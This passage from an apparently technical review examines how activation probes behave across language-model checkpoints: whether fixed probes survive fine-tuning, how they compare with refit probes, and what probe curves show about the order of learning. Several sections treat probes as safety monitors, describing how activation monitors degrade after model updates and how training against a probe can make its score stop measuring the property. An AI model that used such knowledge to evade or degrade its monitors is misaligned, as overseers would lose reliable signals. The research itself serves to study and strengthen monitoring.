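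AUROC understates how much the probes' scores moved. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A fixed probe can also miss an improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed probe's AUROC went from 0.908 on the base model to 0.897 on the distilled one, a change within the margin of error, while a probe trained on the distilled model reached 0.930.

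Probes for other properties hold up less well after fine-tuning. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes for four properties on two models after twelve kinds of update, at six layers. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, it fell that far in only about 2%. Probes for personal information failed most often, in 57% of all cases, and probes trained on the prompts that Tsatsos used failed least, in 8%. The two studies agree on the prompts they share, but Tsatsos's result may not hold for other properties.

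Pretraining seems to move activations further than fine-tuning does. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the directions for traits such as sycophancy through the pretraining of OLMo 3. The earliest direction they could extract had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final one (an angle of about 73°), and most of the movement came early. The angle may be an overestimate, because they computed each direction from text that the checkpoint generated, which also changed during training. Late in a run, directions can be nearly constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports cosines of at least 0.998 between the probes from three post-training stages of OLMo 3, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) between those probes and the base model's.

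*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines between the weights of separately trained probes. Tsatsos points out that two probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree, so these cosines may exaggerate how far the directions in the activations have rotated.

Whether a probe can be reused can also depend on the token. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed six families of language models for whether a human or an AI had written a text. On the text's own tokens, probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss, although many scored so close to the maximum that a small loss would not have shown. On the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, transfer in the upper third of the layers reduced the separation between the classes by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations. Probes refit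 to the post-trained models were also less accurate on that token in four of the six families, on at least one kind of text. Post-training had therefore both rearranged the information at that token and made some of it harder to read.

### Reinforcement learning on code

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested both designs on the same checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model during reinforcement learning that rewarded it for its code. The probe had to predict which word a prompt had paired with a given name, a task from their earlier work on model errors. Both designs started at an accuracy of 0.864 because they use the same probe at the first checkpoint. The fixed probe's accuracy fell at every later checkpoint they sampled and ended at 0.714, while the refit probe's ended at 0.792.

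The refit probe lost 0.072, and the fixed probe lost a further 0.078. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that the fixed probe had become less compatible with the later checkpoints. The first loss might be information that training destroyed and the further loss might be rotation, but they decline to make this split.

Their caution is justified, because a linear refit probe can lose accuracy if the information has taken a nonlinear form or if the probe now needs more labelled examples to find it. The fixed probe's further loss could come from a shift or uneven stretching of the activations as well as from a rotation. The refit probe's decline is also less certain than the fixed probe's, since another part of the paper detects no trend for a refit probe during this training.

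### Realigning the activations

A third measurement helps to tell movement from loss. Run the same inputs through the old and the new checkpoint, and let $h_i$ and $h'_i$ be the activations for input $i$. Then fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones,

$$\min_{M,c}\; \sum_i \lVert M h'_i + c - h_i \rVert^2,$$

and apply the old probe to the mapped activations of held-out examples. The fit needs no labels. The score of the old probe becomes

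$$w\cdot(Mh' + c) + b = (M^\top w)\cdot h' + (w\cdot c + b),$$

which is just another linear probe on $h'$. If accuracy recovers, a linear classifier can still read the property from the new activations, and the fixed probe failed only because they had moved.

Duan tried this on 216 cases. The fixed probe needed repair in 111 of them, and the map repaired all 111, where repair means recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse. In a separate check on 42 cases, retraining the probe with labels recovered a median of 98% of what the fixed probe had lost. So most of the damage to fixed probes from these updates came from the activations moving. Nobody has reported the same test for the reinforcement-learning run on code.

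Forgetting is easier to find when a network learns several tasks one after another. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) used refit probes to measure it in this setting.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measures forgetting as the drop in a refit probe's accuracy on the old task after the network has learned a new one. The network's own readout for the old task acts like a fixed probe, because it stays the same while the layers below it change. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), an image network's accuracy on its first task fell to zero after it had learned later tasks. A refit probe's accuracy fell only from 0.616 to 0.468, so the readout alone would overstate how much the network had forgotten.

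In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) applied the linear map to individual features of such networks. Realigning the activations with the map recovered many of the features that seemed to have vanished after the network learned a new task. It recovered nearly all of them when the network was trained with one method that limits forgetting. Recovery tended to become less complete as the network learned more tasks.

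### One probe for several checkpoints

The same problem arises in neuroscience. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from mice that ran through a virtual maze over several weeks. A linear decoder fitted to one day's activity estimated the animal's position less accurately on more distant days, although the animals' behaviour hardly changed. Decoders fitted separately to each day's activity worked.

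They also trained a single decoder on data from many days. It did slightly but significantly worse than the daily ones. A further variant connects the two extremes. It fits weights $w_d$ for every day $d$ together and penalises changes from one day to the next:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_D}\; \sum_{d} L_d(w_d) + \lambda \sum_{d} \lVert w_{d+1} - w_d \rVert^2,$$

where $L_d$ is the decoding error on day $d$. With $\lambda = 0$ every day has its own decoder, and a very large $\lambda$ forces all days to share one. Allowing the weights to change by roughly 12% to 25% per session removed most of the disadvantage.

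The same methods would work for checkpoints. A probe trained on activations from several checkpoints can be applied to all of them without favouring the one where training started. But it has to use a single direction that works tolerably well at all of them, so its accuracy at any one checkpoint may be lower than that of a probe refit there.

### Predicting the model's own success

The main recent argument for reusing a probe comes from Liu and colleagues, whose probes predict how likely a language model is to solve the problem in a prompt. Unlike a part of speech or the truth of a statement, this likelihood changes as the model improves, so a reused probe's predictions have to change with it.

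Their pipeline has three steps:

1. At one checkpoint, the model answers every training prompt several times, eight times during pretraining. The share of correct answers is the prompt's label.
2. The probe learns to predict this share from the model's activations on the prompt, with squared error as the loss.
3. At later checkpoints, the model processes the test prompts once without writing any answers. The average of the probe's predictions estimates the benchmark score.

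Liu and colleagues call their small transformer probe the submodel. It runs beside the language model. At layer $k$ it combines its own previous state $Z^{(k-1)}$ with the model's activations $H^{(k)}$, which a trained matrix $W^{(k)}$ first converts to the probe's width:

$$Z^{(k)} = \mathrm{Decoder}^{(k)}\big(Z^{(k-1)} + W^{(k)}H^{(k)}\big).$$

After the last layer, a linear function of the state at the final token is passed through a sigmoid to give a prediction between 0 and 1. The submodel can therefore use how activations change from layer to layer.

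To compute AUROC, Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as solved if at least half of the answers were correct. At step 800,000 of OLMo 3's pretraining, the submodel scored 0.789 and the linear probe 0.581. This gap may not come entirely from nonlinearity, because the linear baseline is the average of one regression per layer, so uninformative layers can dilute informative ones. The baseline's results ranged from 0.471 on a mathematics benchmark to 0.731 on a reasoning benchmark. The submodel got most of its signal from the first half of the network, reaching 0.773 with only the first 16 of 32 layers and 0.701 with only the first eight.

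The probe cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint from 0.78 to 0.05 hours, but setting it up took 8.4 hours, 5.9 to generate the labels and 2.5 to train it. A reused probe therefore starts to save time overall at about the twelfth checkpoint. Refitting it at every checkpoint would take almost eleven times as long as running the benchmarks, so the method saves time only if the probe can be reused.

Liu and colleagues tested reuse by applying probes from early checkpoints to later ones. The AUROC of the submodel was:

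| Checkpoint (step) | Probe from step 200,000 | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| 400,000 | 0.735 | 0.749 |
| 600,000 | 0.752 | 0.777 |
| 800,000 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.738 | 0.767 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.741 | 0.771 |

The old probe never scored more than 0.03 below the new one. A different design, which predicts success by adding small trainable corrections to the model's own weights, got worse much faster. When it was trained at step 200,000, its score fell from 0.674 to 0.568 by the last checkpoint, probably because the corrections no longer suited the changed weights.

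### What AUROC leaves out

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture. Their AUROC results do not establish this, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks prompts within one checkpoint, while monitoring a training run requires the probe to rank checkpoints.

A predictor that has memorised how hard each prompt is and ignores the model could keep a high AUROC at every checkpoint, because hard problems tend to stay harder than easy ones throughout training. But its predicted benchmark score would never change. The submodel could have learned something similar, since its training data came from a single checkpoint, where all the variation in success is between prompts. The baselines do not include a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt, which would show how high an AUROC difficulty alone can produce.

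The best evidence on this point is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues damaged the checkpoint from step 800,000 by adding random noise to its weights:

| Noise level | True score | Predicted score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The probe ranked the three versions correctly, so it responds to the state of the model. But the true score fell by 0.205 and the prediction by only 0.060, less than a third as much. AUROC hardly moved while the model lost two fifths of its score. These results support the researchers' suggestion that the probe can warn of serious damage, but they are weak support for using it to choose between neighbouring checkpoints, whose true scores may differ by a point or two. The direct test would compare the rankings by predicted and true score over many checkpoints.

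In a second model, Apertus-8B, the level of the predictions drifted while AUROC fell only slightly. A probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.781 there and 0.743 on the last checkpoint, at step 2,627,000. Its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109 there, so about half of the increase came from reusing the old probe, and the rest came from the last checkpoint being harder to predict.

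Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could train the probe on the evaluation questions, since overfitting to those questions is acceptable as long as the probe transfers across checkpoints. That would make it easier for the probe to memorise how hard each question is, and the predicted score might then change even less when the model does. Training on several checkpoints at once seems a better remedy, because the training data would include the same prompt with different outcomes.

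They also propose using the probe's predictions to adjust the training data during a run. Once a probe's score influences training, the score is no longer an independent measure, because training can improve it without improving the property it is meant to measure. It is therefore useful to check with a freshly fitted probe, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does.

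## What probe curves have shown about the order of learning

Researchers have probed language models throughout training since 2018, and most of their curves show the same broad order. Probes can read parts of speech and other grammatical categories early, while their accuracy on particular people, places and facts keeps improving for much longer. Researchers have done similar studies on a chess network and a model that writes short programs. Nearly all of these studies fit a new probe at every checkpoint, so they show when a property became readable but not when the model began to use it.

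### Parts of speech and topics

The first of these studies did not get its main result from probe accuracy. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer recurrent network on Wikipedia for 50 epochs and concluded that it learned parts of speech earlier than topics. They trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict the part of speech or topic of the next word, and measured how similar the language model's activations were to each tagger's. Their measure first reduces each set of activations to the directions that carry 99% of its variance, which gives two matrices $A'$ and $B'$. It then looks for vectors $w$ and $v$ that make the two projections correlate as strongly as possible:

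$$\rho = \frac{\langle w^\top A',\, v^\top B'\rangle}{\lVert w^\top A'\rVert\,\lVert v^\top B'\rVert}.$$

In the recurrent layers, the model became most similar to the part-of-speech tagger. Its similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and took the longest to settle. But the model was more similar to a control tagger trained on shuffled topics than to the real topic tagger, so the curve may not show the model learning topics.

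Saphra and Lopez also tried ordinary probes with one nonlinear layer, and judged probes ineffective for studying how a model learns. Accuracy hardly changed over the 50 epochs, although the language model was still improving. One likely reason is that the probes could memorise each word's most common tag. Another is that the first checkpoint came after a full epoch, or 227 million words, which may have been too late to show the rise in accuracy.

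### Grammar before facts

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, followed ALBERT through a million training steps. ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They fitted linear probes to its eighth layer for four properties: parts of speech, types of phrase, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). All four curves rose together. The two grammatical ones levelled off after about 100,000 steps, while the semantic-role curve peaked near 150,000, then fell slightly. They concluded that ALBERT develops syntax and semantics at the same time, but curves like these could miss a small lead for one of them.

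They tested factual knowledge without a probe, by giving ALBERT sentences such as "The native language of [X] is [Y]" with the answer masked and checking its guess. Accuracy stayed level for some kinds of fact and went up and down for others, and the final checkpoint was not always the best. They also took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps of pretraining and fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average score was 80.23 at step 250,000 and rose only to 81.50 with further training. GLUE scores and probe accuracy thus both rose early and then flattened, but this gives little indication of whether they would rank the later checkpoints in the same order.

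The most-detailed comparison of grammar with other kinds of knowledge comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*. They trained RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints with five sets of tasks. For each task they noted how much training the model needed to reach 97% of its best score:

| Tasks | Method | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
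| Parts of speech, phrases, names, grammatical links | Linear probe | 20% |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | Model's own output | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Model's own output | Mostly more than half |
| Reasoning | Model's own output | Many tasks never learned |

Only the first row comes from probes on frozen activations. Comparing it directly with the row for facts would be unfair, because a probe is trained on labelled examples and the facts row measures the model's own output without that training. The second row allows a fairer comparison and shows the same order, with grammar learned before facts and common sense. The order also held when Liu, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on encyclopaedia articles, news or stories alone, and on 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text. These results are good evidence about roughly when each kind of knowledge is learned.

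Their controls also show why the probes had to be linear. In a pilot study, nonlinear probes sometimes scored almost as high on an untrained RoBERTa as on a trained one, so their curves would have shown hardly any learning.

The two studies seem to disagree about how factual knowledge develops, since Chiang and colleagues saw no general improvement. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of questions. In RoBERTa, accuracy on the questions Chiang's group used also levelled off quickly, while accuracy on two other collections kept improving. The point at which a model appears to learn facts therefore depends partly on which facts are tested.

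Liu, Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned 14 of the checkpoints on eight benchmarks. Scores for judging whether a sentence is grammatical reached 97% of their best after 16% of pretraining, and scores for judging the sentiment of a film review did so after 32%. Benchmarks that require common sense came last. So the order of tasks in the probe results roughly holds for fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the checkpoint with the best probe score is the best one to fine-tune.

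### The first 20,000 steps

Most of the change in these curves happens before many public checkpoint series begin. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied five BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. The earliest public checkpoint after the start came at step 20,000 of two million, when many probe scores were already close to their final values. So they retrained the models from the same starting weights and saved 29 more checkpoints, giving them 290 models to probe on nine tasks.

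The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the probe finds, rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Parts of speech and topics both passed 90% of their final score around step 10,000, so topics did not come later than parts of speech in these models. Grammatical dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000. Scores for names of people and organisations kept improving after that, and sentiment and logical inference had a second, smaller rise late in training. The five models differed little.

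By step 10,000 these models had processed 133 million tokens, fewer than Saphra and Lopez's network had by its first checkpoint. The two kinds of network learn differently, but the comparison supports the suspicion that the earlier probes started too late.

The best evidence in *Subspace Chronicles* for an order of learning comes from comparing classes within a single task. The named-entity probe stopped improving on times and numbers after about 10,000 steps but kept improving on persons and organisations. The part-of-speech probe improved for longest on nouns. Each comparison uses the same dataset, probe and checkpoints, so differences between datasets can't explain the results. The classes still differ in how common they are and how hard they are to tell apart. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that closed classes such as pronouns settle early, while new names keep appearing in training.

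A high score did not always reflect training. Probes on the untrained models already exceeded 60% F1 for parts of speech and coreference, probably because they memorised each word's fixed random vector. F1 for question answering stayed near 50%, the rate for guessing, which shows only that a linear probe could not do the task. But the number of bits needed to encode the labels with a probe's help kept falling, so the probes were finding more information than F1 showed.

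They also fine-tuned the models from five points in training. For most tasks, the largest gains again came between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Parts of speech were the exception, because even an untrained model could reach the final score after fine-tuning. For that task, probe accuracy rises clearly during training, but fine-tuned performance does not.

### Recent results from Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) looks for 35 categories of word in the readout of the 160-million-parameter model, which has one weight vector for each token. These probes use weights rather than activations, but it is just as hard to date when a category is learned. A category's onset is the first checkpoint at which balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) reaches 0.55 or 0.05 more than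 at step 0, whichever is higher, and stays at least that high for the next two checkpoints. All onsets fell between steps 128 and 1,000. Random and shuffled-label controls support the claim that the categories became readable during this period. The evidence about their order is much weaker, because 19 of the 35 categories share an onset at step 256 and the checkpoints are too far apart to show any order among them.

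Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two larger Pythia models for 12 properties at 19 checkpoints. They subtracted the score on a control task from each probe score and dated each property by the steepest rise of the resulting curve $M$. If $M_k$ is the height of the curve at the checkpoint from step $t_k$, the steepest interval between neighbouring checkpoints is the one with the largest value of

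$$\frac{M_{k+1} - M_k}{\log(t_{k+1}/t_k)},$$

and the onset is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

One property, whether an upcoming verb would be singular or plural, allowed a comparison between the probe and the model's own output. The probe predicted this from activations just before the verb. Averaged over layers, its accuracy rose most steeply near step 297. The model's preference for the grammatical verb rose most steeply near step 1,414, about two checkpoints later. This suggests that information about number was readable from the activations before the model made full use of it.

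The gap may be smaller than it looks. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb scored 0.847, and the probe reached 0.93 only at around step 1,000. Some of the probe's early rise could therefore come from the last word alone, although the control task should remove part of that effect. The two scores also come from different sentences. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that nobody has independently validated the assumption that changes in probe accuracy directly reflect what a model is learning.

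Models don't always learn grammar first. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that models learned verb meanings before syntax, whether they were trained on speech to children, conversation or written text. Their syntax scores were still near chance while their scores for meaning were rising. The paper warns that this order depends on how it measured syntax.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and related properties

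Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, probed 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each of five datasets, they trained a linear probe on each of the 32 layers at every checkpoint, or 11,520 probes per dataset. The probes for four of the datasets were trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, toxic from harmless, stereotyped from fair, and privacy-aware from careless. Those for the fifth were trained to detect sentences in which 5% of the letters had changed case.

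Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, with the highest values in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues conclude that a model can distinguish these concepts early in pretraining. The curves support the claim that a probe can separate the labeled examples early, but doing so doesn't always require the concept. For instance, the altered sentences differ from the originals only in their capital letters. Without a baseline that uses only surface words, it is also hard to know how much of the accuracy for truth or toxicity comes from individual words.

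The later ups and downs in accuracy may not reflect changes in the model. The truthfulness dataset has 817 questions, and a random fifth of each dataset served as the test set. If the truthfulness test set had 163 independent items and the probe labelled 80% correctly, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. Across 360 checkpoints, swings of that size would be common even if the model had stopped changing.

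Qian and colleagues also used the checkpoints to steer a chat model that others had fine-tuned from Amber. At a given checkpoint, they took the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples and added this direction to the chat model's activations. The direction from the halfway checkpoint raised the chat model's share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%. Checkpoints with higher probe accuracy tended to supply better directions, but this ranks checkpoints by their usefulness for steering another model, not by their own truthfulness.

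### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied when human chess concepts became readable in its network, and in which layers, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions by features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers fitted a linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint. Because each layer has 16,384 activations, they used a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero.

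Probe accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around step 32,000 of a million, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. Probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score before step 16,000. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer or later could predict it with an $R^2$ above 0.75, and accuracy levelled off at about step 128,000. The learning rate had dropped to a tenth of its initial value at step 100,000, which may have contributed to the plateau.

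The claim about timing has unusually good support. McGrath and colleagues used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint, so changes in AlphaZero's play could not affect the test. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets for comparison. When they repeated the analysis on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" states that no particular $R^2$ separates a concept that is present from one that is absent. The probe's largest errors show one reason. In the 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture the black queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search through future moves, so its score for the position ignores them. These errors came from a difference between two ways of scoring a position, not from a gap in what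 AlphaZero had learned.

In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of each position. Material dominated the predictions early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. This comes closer than probe accuracy to showing when AlphaZero began to use each concept, although it is still a correlation.

### Programs and what they do

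*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) compared probe accuracy with task performance. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter language model on half a million short programs that move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the model saw five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never the steps in between. At the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

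Every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of training, the model wrote programs and probes were fitted to its activations. After each command, the probes predicted the robot's position relative to its start, its direction, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. In the second half of training, the probe score rose with the share of correct programs. A linear fit between the two had an $R^2$ of 0.904 for linear probes, 0.886 for probes with one hidden layer, and 0.821 for probes with two.

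In the first half of training, the probe scores were erratic and often high, although only about 10% of the programs were correct. About a fifth of the way through, the model answered every request with the same nine commands to pick up a marker. The robot never moved, so the probe's task was trivial. This could happen because the probes read activations from the model's own programs, which changed from one checkpoint to the next. A fixed set of programs would have avoided the problem, as the fixed positions did for AlphaZero.

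Jin and Rinard dealt with it through a control. They kept the activations but changed the meaning of the commands, recalculated where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only a list of the commands, a probe should be able to learn either set of meanings equally well. At the end of training, the scores were:

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
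|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe read the real meanings more accurately than the swapped ones, which supports the claim that the model represents something of what its programs do. Early in training, the probes read both equally well, so the high early scores disappear when the swapped score is subtracted from the real one. The control also shows how much a stronger probe can compute itself, since swapping left and right lowers the accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers by less than two points.

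The $R^2$ values are weaker evidence about ranking because they come from about ten checkpoints, over which both scores mostly rose. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period correlate strongly, so a high $R^2$ doesn't show that the probe could be used to pick the better of two neighbouring checkpoints.

### Why the order depends on the threshold

To say that one property appears before another, a researcher needs a rule for dating each of them. The usual rule is a threshold, and the step at which a curve crosses it depends on how difficult the dataset is as well as on the model. Suppose that probe accuracy on a two-class problem follows

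$$a(t) = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{t + 1000},$$

where $t$ is the training step and $A$ is the level that the curve approaches. The model makes half of its eventual progress by step 1,000, whatever the value of $A$. Now take two properties that develop at exactly this pace. One has an easy dataset with $A = 0.97$, and the other a hard one with $A = 0.77$, which are roughly the plateaus that *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports for single words and for meanings that depend on several words. Different rules give these onsets:

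| Rule | Easy dataset (step) | Hard dataset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches 0.55 | 119 | 227 |
| Accuracy reaches 0.75 | 1,136 | 12,500 |
| Accuracy reaches 90% of its maximum | 3,845 | 2,506 |
| Accuracy makes 90% of its total gain | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Steepest rise on a logarithmic scale | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the property with the easy dataset seems to appear eleven times as early as the other, but at a threshold of 90% of the maximum, it seems to appear later. Neither difference is related to when the model learned the two properties.

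Factors such as ambiguous labels, rare classes and too few training examples can make a dataset hard for a probe. If they lower the whole curve by the same proportion, the last two rules correct for them, but they can also change the curve's shape. With few labels, for example, a probe may miss weak early structure that it would detect with more, and then every rule gives a later date.

Thresholds relative to the maximum also fail when the untrained network already scores well. If a probe's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.65, it starts above the threshold of 0.585 (90% of 0.65). In Liu, Wang and colleagues' reasoning tests, RoBERTa got its best score on one task before any training, so the 90% rule counts that task as learned at step 0, although the model never learned it.

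The choice of dating rule has also changed real results. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the gradients of the training loss were concentrated in the directions that each probe used, again after subtracting a control. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the first peak of this measure came before the steepest rise in probe score for 11 of 12 properties. The count fell to 8 when they used the highest peak instead, and to 4 when they used the point at which the measure had accumulated half of its total over training.

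The same happens when the model answers questions without a probe. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models from several families on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. When the threshold was instead a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach a large fraction of its low best score early without being able to do the task.

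That is a sensible reason to prefer fixed thresholds for comparing models on one task, but they aren't a fair way to compare tasks, because a hard task will cross 80% late in every model. Liu, Sun and colleagues also gave the same final rank to all tasks that a model never learned, so tasks that were too hard for both models in a pair increase their measured agreement. A stable order across models can therefore reflect the datasets' relative difficulty. One way to check is to use several rules to time learning on the same curves and keep only the timing differences that appear under every rule, preferably differences between classes within a single dataset.

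## When probe accuracy flattens before learning stops

In many training runs, probe accuracy rises for only the first few per cent of the steps and then stays flat, although the network is still learning. This happens partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a probe can come close to that long before training has finished moving the classes apart.

### Why accuracy stops responding

Suppose that the activations of two equally common classes form round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres are a distance $d$ apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres. An example falls on the wrong side only if it lies more than $d/2$ from its own centre in the direction of the other one, so the best possible accuracy is

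$$\mathrm{Acc}(d) = \Phi(d/2),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If training moves the centres from 2 to 4 apart, accuracy rises from 84.1% to 97.7%. Moving them from 4 to 8 apart raises it only to 99.997%. On a test set of 500 examples, this second doubling removes about 11 errors and usually leaves none, so further separation has no visible effect. AUROC flattens even sooner. For these clouds it equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is already 99.8% at $d=4$.

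### Two early plateaus in language models

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes had to separate sentences containing a morally loaded word from otherwise identical neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Averaged over the model's 16 layers, accuracy rose from 0.586 at step 0 to 0.942 at step 4,000. It was 0.953 at step 36,000, so the curve was almost flat for nearly nine tenths of this period.

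*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) found an even earlier plateau in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. For each of 164 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, a probe had to distinguish the construct's first word in its proper role from the same word in a comment, a string or a name. Median accuracy was 0.653 on the untrained model, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint (after 1,000 of about 485,000 steps) and 0.999 at the end of training.

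The model still had plenty to learn about these constructs after step 1,000. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) measured its loss at places where a construct's grammar restricts the next token, for example by requiring a colon. Between the first checkpoint and 4% of the way through training, this loss fell in 15 of 24 series. Loss also fell steeply where a program reuses a name that the construct introduced, going from 5.6 to 2.5 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms) for `for` loops. Median probe accuracy rose by 0.001 over the same period.

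Probe accuracy can flatten for several reasons, and the curve alone does not show which. Single words may be enough to predict the labels, the labels may not allow a higher score, or the probe may be too weak to read what the activations contain.

### Labels that single words give away

Reblitz-Richardson compared the moral-word dataset with three others. On each one he also ran a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains:

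| Dataset | Difference within a pair | Words-only accuracy | Step at which the probe reaches 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | One loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | One adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Compositional moral | One or two mild words | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammar | Word order or agreement | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The probes reached 0.70 in the same order as the words-only scores. The moral-word curve may therefore have risen and flattened so early because the model soon learned to separate loaded words from neutral ones, which takes much less than representing whether an action is wrong.

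The compositional pairs make this shortcut harder to use. Both sentences in a pair describe the same action, and one or two milder words determine whether it is right. For example, someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, or gives the last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The 200 pairs follow four patterns, depending on whether these words concern the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved.

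A words-only classifier can still learn that "humiliate" goes with the immoral label. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three patterns and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words. At the end of pretraining, the probes averaged 0.848 on this test and the words-only classifier scored 0.598. In the early checkpoints, the probes' score rose from 0.55 at step 0 to about 0.82 at step 9,000 and then hardly changed.

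These results rule out a probe that memorises particular words, but not one that uses how positive or negative a word is. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" come from different patterns, but language models tend to give negative words similar vectors. A direction that separates positive words from negative ones could therefore transfer between patterns even if the model had not combined those words with their context. The words-only classifier can't use this similarity, because it treats all words as unrelated. A probe on the model's word vectors, before any layer has added context, would be a better baseline.

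### Limits set by the labels or the probe

A probe cannot score near the maximum on some properties, because the input does not determine the label. Garg (2026) calculated this limit exactly in *How High Is 0.6?* for small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. Each input lists the studies' reported effects and sampling variances. The true effects also vary between studies by a hidden amount, which the model has to infer to weight the studies properly. The probe predicts the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden amount.

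Garg places the probe's $R^2$ between a floor, which is the best $R^2$ possible from a simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from all of it:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

For the largest model, the probe scored 0.64 between a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so it recovered 78% of the available range. A curve that levels off at 0.64 here is closer to its limit than it looks. On data with relatively more sampling error, the probe scored only 0.40, because the data were less informative and not because the activations were worse. The ceiling dropped to 0.47, and the probe recovered 82% of the available range.

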